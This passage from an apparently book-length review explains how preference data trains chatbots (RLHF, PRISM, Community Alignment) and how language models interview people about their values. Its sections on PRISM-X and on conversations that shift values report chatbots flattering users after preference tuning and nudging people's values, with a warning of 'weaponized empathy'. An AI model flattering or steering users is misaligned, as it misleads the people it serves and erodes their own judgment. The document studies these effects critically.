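Here s is the logistic function, which converts the difference between the two scores into the Bradley-Terry probability of the respondent's choice. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2 points and the rejected one 1 point. The probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss. This is the same maximum likelihood estimation that produced weights for kidney patients, with a large network in place of a short list of weights.

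The chatbot then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the respondents, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

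Developers have since changed parts of this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons to adjust the chatbot without a separate reward model, and some training now relies on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ghafouri and colleagues expect human comparisons to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), training on comparisons of chatbot answers usually assumes that one answer has a fixed probability of beating another and that disagreement is noise around it. Even if that were true, the probability would reveal something about raters' values only if the answers differed on something the raters cared about, and the raters could judge the difference and weren't responding mainly to style.

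### Who answers, and what they talk about

Much of the evidence on these points comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which links people's ratings of chatbots to detailed information about the raters. The raters were 1,500 English-speaking online workers recruited in late 2023. About 300 were from the UK and another 300 from the US, with each group matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The rest were recruited through 33 studies in other countries. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

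Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their use of chatbots and their values. They rated how important it was that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on, and wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants said how well that model's first answer had performed and why they had chosen it. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

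Participants broadly agreed that an AI should be factual, giving this an average importance rating of 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, which received an average rating of 54.

The models' rankings also depended on who was rating and what they discussed. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, while Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. These models are long outdated, and any single shift could be partly due to chance, since rankings based on 100 people proved very noisy. Different groups also ask about different things, which could make them appear to disagree about the models. But people who asked nearly the same question still rated the answers differently. For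 example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?"

No model came close to satisfying everybody. Kirk and colleagues estimated that if US participants saw the most popular model's answer beside three others chosen at random, they would rate it highest 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### Do the answers differ on anything people value?

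Respondents can choose only among the answers they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a devout respondent has to pick one of them, and the comparison can't reveal that they wanted a reply that draws on their faith.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Meta, tested how often this happens in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had edited to express different values. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from international research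 on values: traditional and religious versus secular views, and an emphasis on security versus self-expression.

People's choices covered the whole range in every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, and the region they covered contained only 41% of people's scores.

That figure probably exaggerates the gap. Each person answered only about 14 questions across the two dimensions, so even random clicking would have spread people's scores out, while each model's score was an average over all the prompts. But the lack of variety is clear even without that figure. When a model independently wrote four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random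 didn't reliably increase the variety.

To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values", instead of generating each independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Traditional answers now appeared in 60% of sets and security-minded ones in 53%.

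The researchers also tested whether varied answers made preferences easier to learn. An AI judge, playing a respondent with one consistent set of values, picked its preferred answers to the PRISM prompts. Training on its choices among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved a chatbot towards the judge's values. When the choices were among varied answers from a single model, fine-tuned chatbots beat the same chatbots before fine-tuning in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, the test shows that varied answers let a chatbot learn a preference, but not how well it would learn from real people, who are less consistent.

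Meta used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Participants explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which may help a learner infer which difference between the answers mattered.

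The designer's problem of choosing features remains when answers are varied, but it is less visible. The model that writes the candidate answers now determines which values they represent. If none of them reflects a value that matters to a respondent, the comparisons can't reveal it.

### Can people judge the answers?

Some answers give respondents almost nothing to judge. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello", a brief greeting with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% of these as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. In another 32%, someone could reasonably judge the answer in more than one way. For instance, one person scored a neutral reply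 about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. PRISM participants also rated several answers side by side, so a greeting might deserve a lower score when it appears next to a better one. Still, a reward model trained on such ratings will not distinguish a number that somebody made up on the spot from any other.

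Other answers contain claims that respondents can't easily check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that 50 PRISM conversations included 12 answers with factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show how training could make a chatbot less truthful even if every respondent wants the truth, because the learner records which answer convinced them.

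Comparisons might reveal more about values if people took more time and care over them. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully before voting. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people picked the higher-quality of two outputs 66.9% of the time. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of these pairs, so the result doesn't show whether people recognised quality or preferred length.

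### Style or substance?

The same difficulty affects most evidence about style. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 PRISM answers, comparing each with other answers to the same prompt. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusals or reminders that the speaker is an AI with 2.1 fewer. Relevance, measured by how similar the answer's language was to the prompt's, was associated with 3.7 more points. Length was the strongest predictor even though PRISM's designers had told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length wouldn't distort the ratings.

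A preference for longer answers could mean that people are easily impressed by length, or that longer answers tell them more, especially when most answers are very short. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but nobody checked independently whether they were. Treating length purely as a bias can also cause errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that reduced the link between length and reward but more than doubled errors on prompts where people had good reason to want, or at least chose, the longer answer. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an earlier attempt to adjust chatbot rankings for style did not establish whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

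People's stated priorities might help show whether their ratings reflect their values. If people who say they value factual answers also rate them higher, their ratings probably reflect that value. Chen and colleagues found no such link, on average, when they measured attributes from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. But participants who gave an attribute high priority did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. Part of the apparent gap between people's stated priorities and their ratings may therefore come from crude measures of the text.

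Specific requests were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. People therefore have lasting differences in how much they value length. But six conversations provide too little data to estimate one person's weights well, a problem that also affected the Moral Machine's models of individual voters. A model trained on everyone's ratings was right 65.8% of the time when predicting which of two answers a participant would rate higher, and adding information about the participant improved its accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points.

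Training a chatbot on people's ratings can turn a slight preference in those ratings into a habit. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the PRISM ratings, then invited 530 of the original participants back after two years to compare versions of it without knowing which was which. In the first round of each conversation, participants chose a version tuned to their own past ratings 31.8% of the time, a version trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time, and the original model 22.0% of the time. The remaining choices went to a version that received a written description of the participant. Most of the individually tuned version's improvement over the original model therefore came from learning what people in general rate highly.

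An AI grader found that the tuned models gave more specific answers than the original model, but also flattered users more and acted more like a friend. Their answers were also longer. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with each of these traits, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Specific answers are probably more useful, but flattery can please someone in a short conversation and still serve them badly over months. The ratings can't distinguish these cases because participants gave none after the conversation ended.

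### What people ask for in their own words

The instructions that PRISM participants wrote before their conversations give a different view of what they wanted. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (June 2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded all 1,500 instructions using a list of values adapted from earlier research. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants. The next most common were friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

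Even people who asked for truthfulness disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted claims backed by experts and reliable sources, some wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. Given the same two answers about a disputed subject, two such people might make opposite choices, and each could honestly report choosing the more truthful answer.

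On other subjects the disagreement was open:

| Request | Mentions | In favour | Mixed or unclear | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should seem human | 229 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| The AI should have guardrails | 162 | 65% | 11% | 23% |

Some participants wanted a chatbot that talks like a person and offers emotional support, while others found that "very creepy" or worried that it would replace human relationships. Participants also disagreed about guardrails, which some supported to prevent harm and others saw as censorship. Training a single reward model on everyone's choices means favoring one side of each disagreement. The friendlier manner of the models in the *PRISM-X* experiment suits people who want a humanlike chatbot but not those who object to one.

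Many participants also set conditions, such as wanting the AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked". One comparison can't show whether a respondent dislikes a friendly tone in every conversation or only in that one. A learner might infer the condition from many comparisons if their settings varied enough.

These written wishes average 40 words and mostly record what came to mind, so a participant who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. The question suggested that the AI might behave differently in professional and storytelling settings, which probably prompted some of the conditions. Two human coders agreed only moderately about which values a text expressed, with a score of 0.49 after correcting for chance. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the participants' own words clearly show that they disagreed about human-likeness and guardrails. When participants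 in the later experiment saw what they had written two years before, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

### Teaching people to answer as the learner expects

If respondents don't judge answers the way a learner assumes, researchers can change the learner or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned the scoring, then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

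Most learners assume that people prefer the clip that earns more points. But people may instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that loses fewer points compared with the best possible play. Suppose both clips show three moves, and each move loses one point. In Clip A, the vehicle collects two coins while driving three squares away from the goal, and scores −1. In Clip B, it drives three squares towards the goal, collects nothing, and scores −3. Clip A earns two points more but leaves the vehicle six squares further from the goal, so its regret is four points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone judging by points earned would have an 88% chance of choosing A, and someone judging by regret would have a 98% chance of choosing B. A learner that assumes the wrong rule for either person will misinterpret that person's choice, even though both people agree on what everything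 in the game is worth.

The researchers tested three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other:

| Method | Participants per group | Did people follow the intended rule more closely? |
|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's points or regret | 39–43 | Yes, for both rules |
| Train people to use the rule | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly, and clearly only for points |

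The last method replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Training people in the points rule carried over to a different game, but training them in regret did not, possibly because calculating regret had tired them out. Showing people the figures is impractical outside an experiment, because a system that already had the figures would not need to ask.

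When people's answers fit the learner's assumption more closely, a vehicle trained on those answers usually played well more often. The exception was people trained to judge by points, who followed that rule more closely than untrained people but whose answers led to worse play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of the points rule, which can leave the learner unable to tell which values lie behind the answers. Answers can therefore fit a learner's assumption very well and still be poor evidence of what people value.

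The researchers say that their methods change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That is reasonable in the game, where everyone had learned the same point values and the only uncertainty was which of two sensible questions a participant was answering. Telling people which one to answer corrects a misunderstanding between them and the learner. The experiment doesn't show that the same would happen with chatbots, where nobody knows people's true values in advance. The two rules also differ little when a respondent judges a single reply, so the results apply more directly to AI systems that carry out long tasks.

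If a company tells people comparing chatbot answers to ignore length, those who mistake long answers for accurate ones will give better evidence that they want accuracy, but those who want detailed answers won't be able to express that preference. Both kinds of people may well be among the respondents, since at least 24% of PRISM participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point and at least 7% asked for a shorter one.

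Asking a narrower question is safer if the company also interprets the results narrowly. "Which answer is more accurate?" is a good question for teaching a chatbot accuracy, but the company shouldn't treat the results as a record of which answer people prefer overall. To find out what an instruction has changed, researchers could ask the same people with and without it, show them the pairs on which their choices differ, and explain why. If most people stand by the choices they made with the instruction, it probably helped them say what they meant. If they go back to the choices they made without it, the instruction was replacing their judgment with the designer's.

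## Can a language model interview people about their values?

An interviewer can ask people why they prefer one chatbot answer to another, whereas a system that learns only from their choices usually has to infer the reason. Decision analysts have long interviewed people about their values, but each interview takes up an expert's time. A language model can interview any number of people and adapt its questions to each one. The quality of the results depends on whether people can put their values into words, whether the questions steer their answers, and whether the model fills gaps in those answers with stereotypes.

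### Asking when it is acceptable to steal bread

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method that needs no list of features or prepared cases. Researchers give a language model the conversation so far and a short description of what to find out, such as when a person thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. They instruct it to write the question that will reveal the most beyond what earlier answers covered. After the interview, the model uses the transcript to estimate how likely the respondent is to say yes to a new case.

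The researchers tried three kinds of question. Some were open, such as how extreme hunger affects the ethics of stealing bread. Others were yes-or-no, such as whether it is ethical to steal bread for a starving child. For the third kind, the model invented edge cases for the respondent to judge, such as taking a loaf from a large corporation to feed one's family.

Respondents could answer any of these questions in their own words. One person had no problem with the corporation case, but added that stealing "to get back at the corporation" would be wrong. Revenge was not part of the question. If limited to yes or no, this person would presumably have said yes, and the answer would not have shown that the motive mattered.

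Li and colleagues tested GATE on 388 people in three domains: which online articles they would read, which strings of text look like valid email addresses, and when stealing bread is acceptable. Each person used one method for up to five minutes and then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 asked the questions and predicted those judgments. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and GPT-4 based its predictions on that instead of a transcript.

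Each prediction's score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. The main measure was how far this score rose above its starting level, added up over the five minutes. An interview that raised the score from 0.6 to 0.7 in the first minute therefore did better on this measure than one that took four minutes to do so.

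All three kinds of interview clearly improved GPT-4's predictions for articles and bread, but only interviews about edge cases did so for email addresses. Yes-or-no questions produced better predictions than written paragraphs in every domain, and people generally found interviews no more demanding than writing.

The evidence is weakest for the moral domain. Only 121 people answered questions about stealing bread, about 30 for each method. The experiment shows that a short interview helps GPT-4 predict someone's views on the subject, but the interview's advantage over a paragraph the person writes unaided could have been due to chance. Stealing bread may also be unusually easy to cover in a paragraph, since every case involves the same act.

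### Keeping track of what is still unknown

In GATE, nothing explicitly records which of a respondent's priorities remain uncertain. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave that job to a separate Bayesian learner. Their method, called OPEN, has six steps:

1. A language model proposes ten features that might matter, such as whether a news article discusses science.
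2. The model ranks the features by importance. The learner starts with no view on whether people like or dislike a feature, but allows a wider range of weights for those near the top.
3. The learner considers comparisons between options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. The language model puts the comparison into words and writes an example to go with each option.
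5. The respondent chooses, and the learner updates its estimate of the weights.
6. To predict a choice between two new articles, the language model scores both on the ten features, and the learner applies the Bradley-Terry model.

Ten features allow 45 different two-feature options and 990 pairs of those options, few enough for a computer to check them all before each question. To update after each answer, the learner keeps a collection of imaginary respondents, each with their own weights. Suppose the real respondent picks Option A over Option B. An imaginary respondent who scores A 1.5 points above B had an 82% chance of making that choice, and one who scores A half a point below B had a 38% chance. The learner gives the first about twice as much influence as the second, then draws a new collection that reflects this.

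Handa and colleagues compared six combinations of question and prediction methods, with about 40 people in each. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's learner made better predictions than GPT-4 with prompting alone did from the same comparisons, and it predicted better from comparisons OPEN selected than from those GPT-4 came up with. GPT-4 predicted much better after open questions than after comparisons, but not as well as the complete OPEN method.

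Results were also significantly worse when participants had to interpret the lists of features themselves instead of reading the comparisons in words. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

The researchers tested OPEN only on news articles. On moral questions, the language model would determine which features can count at all, as designers did in the kidney surveys. Its ranking of those features would matter too, because the learner starts with a strong prior that low-ranked features have little effect. It therefore needs more evidence to detect that one of them is somebody's main concern. People with unusual priorities would probably be the hardest to learn about.

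### What has changed since GPT-4

GPT-4 is long outdated, so these experiments are a poor guide to how well a current model would interview people or predict their answers. Researchers now also train models to ask good questions, rather than only instructing them to. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete user profile, generate questions that the profile answers, and then remove the answers one at a time. They train a model to ask for the missing information. Training made the model significantly better at eliciting preferences and at asking "funnel questions", which start broad and become more specific. *TO-GATE* (2025) instead trains a model by penalising questions that reveal little, and adds a component that summarises the answers.

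These gains may not fully carry over to real people. *TO-GATE* used conversations generated by GPT-4 and acknowledges that real ones could differ. *ProCompNav* (2026) tested clarifying questions for a navigation system. Its simulated users gave long answers to open questions, but 89% of real people's answers in Korean contained three words or fewer. All 20 participants preferred yes-or-no questions, which they answered in a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds for open ones. People may say more about their values than about an object they want a machine to find, but a model trained on talkative simulated users could still learn to ask broad questions that real people barely answer.

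Simulated respondents may be least reliable on moral questions. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 play respondents, and for the bread questions they gave it an ethical theory such as Kantianism. Methods that worked well on the simulated respondents tended to work well on real people for articles and emails, but not for the bread questions.

OPEN's finding that an explicit learner made better predictions than a language model may still be relevant. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a test in which a model estimates the same user's preferences in two ways. Suppose the model estimates that a user would pay at most $50 for one item, on sale for $40, and at most $80 for another, on sale for $60. The second offer leaves the user $10 better off than the first, so its price could rise by $10 before the user became indifferent between them. If the model gives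 a different figure when asked directly how much the price could rise, its estimates are inconsistent. As the paper's title indicates, models' judgments failed this test. A learner like OPEN's avoids such inconsistencies because every prediction comes from the same weights on ten features, but it can represent only preferences that fit those features.

### Can people put their values into words?

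People don't always describe their own preferences correctly. One GATE participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Written descriptions of email addresses made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse, although this could have been chance. Someone describing their moral views could also think only of typical cases, and an interviewer can help by asking about unusual ones.

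Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted people's choices between articles less well than the weights OPEN had learned. This is partly because a ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than another, which people find hard to state. The researchers also concluded that the rankings poorly reflected what people preferred.

That conclusion is reasonable for news articles, where the aim is to predict what someone will want to read. It is less clear for moral questions, where some people, like the food pantry director in Lee and colleagues' study, trust their principles more than their reactions to individual cases. GATE and OPEN both judge an interview by how well it predicts later answers, so an interview that accurately recorded the director's principles would look worse than one that captured his reactions.

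### Inferring values from casual conversation

A model could also infer people's values without asking about them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this on 20 people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks. For about a month, the participants exchanged messages with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions told it to chat like a good friend and didn't mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about subjects such as work, friends and video games.

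The study used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as broad goals that guide a person's life across situations. Participants filled in Schwartz's 57-question survey, which measures 19 values on a six-point scale. A language model then answered the same survey for them, using only their chats.

The model's answers matched the participants' exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, but two sets of random answers would come within one point 44% of the time. A model can also score well by predicting the same answers for everyone. For the value of developing one's own ideas, 75% of the model's answers came within one point, but agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.01. Its answers apparently fit the group but did not distinguish between its members. Chance-corrected agreement was higher for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

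Participants then compared two charts of their values, one based on their survey answers and one from the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the survey chart, and five preferred the model's. The survey also had weaknesses. One participant who chose the model's chart had misread some questions, and another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale.

The researchers also had a model answer questions in each participant's voice, such as what the wealthy owe society. It based its answers on different information, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them:

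| Basis for the model's answers | Average resemblance (0–100%) |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
| The participant's survey scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 35% |

Answers based on random values scored 51%, partly because they were pleasant and vague enough to suit almost anyone. The baseline for the 77% is therefore 51%, not zero. A month of chats also did little better than 57 survey answers. Even that small lead may come from style, because participants rated both the opinion and its wording, and only the chats showed how they wrote.

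### Filling the gaps

No participant discussed all 19 values in a month of small talk, so the model had to rate some of them with little or no evidence. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated being wealthy at 5, but the model gave it 2, citing a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch.

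Indirect evidence sometimes led to the right answer. The model inferred that another participant cared about national stability from his interest in strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. It rated the value 5 out of 6, as he had. But it is hard for someone reading the results to tell a good inference from a bad one, since each comes with a score and a fluent explanation.

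The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from its training data. If so, the model is most likely to misrepresent people with traditional values. The study may have included few of them, since its participants were young and comfortable with technology.

A model that interviews people can more easily avoid mistaking silence about a value for indifference to it than a model that only reads chats. Designers could have the interviewer mark a value as unknown when it has no evidence, and then ask about it. This would prevent the mistake but take more of the respondent's time.

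### When an explanation changes someone's mind

One participant had rated national security at 5, but the model gave it 2. The model's stated reason was that he never talked about it. After reading this, he replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but Yun and colleagues see his reply as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment.

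Another participant had rated caring for nature 5, while the model rated it 2. After reading the explanation, she thought the difference was fair because she did little to protect nature. Her survey answer may still have been right, since people can care about something without acting on it. In both cases, the participant's agreement doesn't show which score was more accurate.

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. The researchers caution that they measured people's perceptions, which a persuasive but wrong explanation can influence. They also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone's values to steer that person for another purpose. They recommend showing users the evidence for and against each interpretation, how uncertain it is, and which messages it is based on.

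Some methods, including interviews that produce "values cards", ask respondents to approve a model's summary of their values. People may approve a summary because it is well written or flattering. A designer could test for this by having people rate their own values before they see the summary, or by occasionally showing them someone else's summary. If many people approve a stranger's summary, then approval of their own is weak evidence that it is accurate.

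### Do the questions change the answers?

Li and colleagues checked whether GATE's interviews had influenced people's judgments. For each test question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had only written a paragraph. They found no shift. But only 30 people had written about bread, and in a group that small, chance can easily move the share on a question by nine percentage points. The check would also miss changes in opposite directions, because they cancel out in the average.

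Later experiments that measured the same people before and after a conversation did find an effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 200 US adults. Participants read about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each one, they wrote advice for the person involved and answered 19 questions from Schwartz's survey.

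Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The other 50 participants formed the control group. They read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma, but they couldn't reply to it.

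The main measure was a person's average rating of seven items about personal interests, such as success and independence, minus their average rating of ten items about other people and social order. All four groups started below zero, meaning they rated the social items higher on average. After the conversations, this score rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more in the three chat groups than in the control group. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 65th or 70th percentile. Most of the change came from higher ratings for success and power, while ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

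By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to almost zero. This suggests that the conversations temporarily made certain values more prominent without changing what people cared about in the long run. Even a brief shift matters if a system records someone's values straight after a conversation, or if the person makes a decision during it.

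The experiment doesn't show which part of the conversation caused the shift. The chat groups spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group did, so extra time to think may have contributed. The models could also raise points that the fixed text left out. The participants were discussing somebody else's problem, and an interview about their own values might influence them more or less. GATE's chatbot asked questions without commenting on the answers, which may be another reason Li and colleagues found no effect.

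*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found a similar effect on opinions. People's views shifted after a voice conversation with a language model, even when the model had no instructions to persuade them. In the control group, which had no such conversation, opinions stayed very stable (the first and second measurements correlated at 0.94), so ordinary variation in people's answers doesn't explain the shift.

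Models instructed to promote a view can have wider or longer-lasting effects. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a model with a deontological stance, which judges acts by duties and rules, strengthened that outlook in the people who talked to it, and this made them more negative about every policy in the study. A model with a utilitarian stance, which judges acts by their consequences, also shifted people's outlook, but it didn't consistently affect their policy views. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none. It is therefore worth instructing an interviewer not to take sides, even if this doesn't remove all influence.

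Respondents' impressions of the interviewer do not reliably reveal this influence. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of how trustworthy, likeable and intelligent the models were did not significantly predict how much their values shifted. The researchers suggest measuring values before the conversation, by another method, or again later. Because the shift faded quickly, repeating a few questions the next day could be an easy check.

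A larger survey doesn't average out an interviewer's influence if that influence shifts most people the same way. Switching models may not help either. All three models in the experiment shifted people towards personal interests, so neither swapping them nor averaging their results would have revealed the effect. Designers could instead have a random sample of respondents answer the same questions without an interviewer. If the two groups' average answers differ, the interview probably influenced the results, but the designers would still have to decide whether it distorted people's views or helped them think.

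## What is gained by asking for principles and reasons?

HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated chatbot answers, includes the user message "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot said it didn't speak "whatever language that is" and asked the user to rephrase in English. In the other, longer answer, it named the two words it didn't know and asked what they meant. The respondent preferred the longer answer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) quotes the respondent's written reason, which was that the shorter answer seemed "a little snarky" and dismissive. Given only the choice, a learner might infer a liking for detail rather than an objection to the tone.

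People could make almost any choice for several different reasons, and each reason would give a chatbot a different rule to follow. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by asking people why they preferred an answer, what principles an AI should follow, or what they pay attention to when they decide. People can also state priorities about a whole pattern of decisions, which comparisons of single cases may miss. The usual result is a constitution, a written list of principles for training or guiding a model.

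Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses such a list to produce training data. A model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer using one principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, an AI judge compares pairs of new answers, again using one principle at a time, and its choices replace human comparisons for the rest of training.

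### Guessing principles from choices

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. It starts with people's choices and looks for a short constitution that would let a language model reproduce them. For each comparison, the model proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies every remaining principle to every comparison, picking one of the two answers or marking the principle as irrelevant. The program discards principles that don't help reproduce the choices or that apply to less than 10% of the comparisons, and ranks the rest by correct picks minus incorrect ones.

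To check that the constitutions carry information, Findeis and colleagues took 65 human comparisons and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in each. GPT-4o wrote a constitution from these and then judged 65 new reversed comparisons. It agreed with 66% of them when it had the constitution and 27% when it didn't. A few sentences were therefore enough to convey preferences opposite to the model's own. With the original choices, the constitution didn't improve agreement, because GPT-4o already predicted them well.

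The method can also uncover patterns that respondents probably wouldn't write down. One candidate principle was to select the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched about 57% of the choices in one large collection of chatbot votes and 58% in PRISM. Probably nobody followed that rule on purpose, but a chatbot trained on the choices could learn it.

Using the method to explain people's reasons is riskier. Findeis and colleagues tried to find out why PRISM participants from one region had ranked Mistral-7b unusually high, and the resulting principles favoured concise answers. But the analysis used only 30 comparisons, and the participant had chosen Mistral's answer in every one. Anything typical of Mistral's writing would fit those choices, whether or not the participants cared about it. The researchers acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same choices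 equally well, and that none of them shows how respondents decided. Their software displays a warning to that effect.

### Adding reasons and general statements

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from both the reasons respondents gave for particular choices in HelpSteer2 and the general statements PRISM participants wrote about how an AI should behave. It includes the general statements because people comparing ordinary answers seldom see a dangerous one, so they have little occasion to mention safety. Safety-related words appear in 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 10.7% of the PRISM statements, and fairness-related words appear in 0.7% and 11.5%, respectively.

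The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles. For example, it splits a request for a friendly AI that remembers past conversations into two principles.
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings. For the general statements, it uses a form of clustering meant to keep different groups of participants represented.
3. The language model summarises the five most central principles in each group as a single new one.
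4. The program scores the new principles and keeps the best five from each kind of text.

The program scores a principle drawn from reasons by dividing the number of choices it predicts correctly by nine more than the number to which it applies. Adding nine penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in all three of its cases scores 3/12, or 0.25, while one that is right in 210 of 300 cases scores 210/309, or 0.68. General statements come with no choices to predict, so the program instead favours groups of statements that are closest in meaning, as a rough sign of agreement. Nobody has voted on the resulting principles. Bell and colleagues call them candidates, which the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on them.

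They then showed 51 online participants two ten-principle constitutions, one from their method and one from Inverse Constitutional AI:

| Which constitution is better? | Grounded | Inverse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 |
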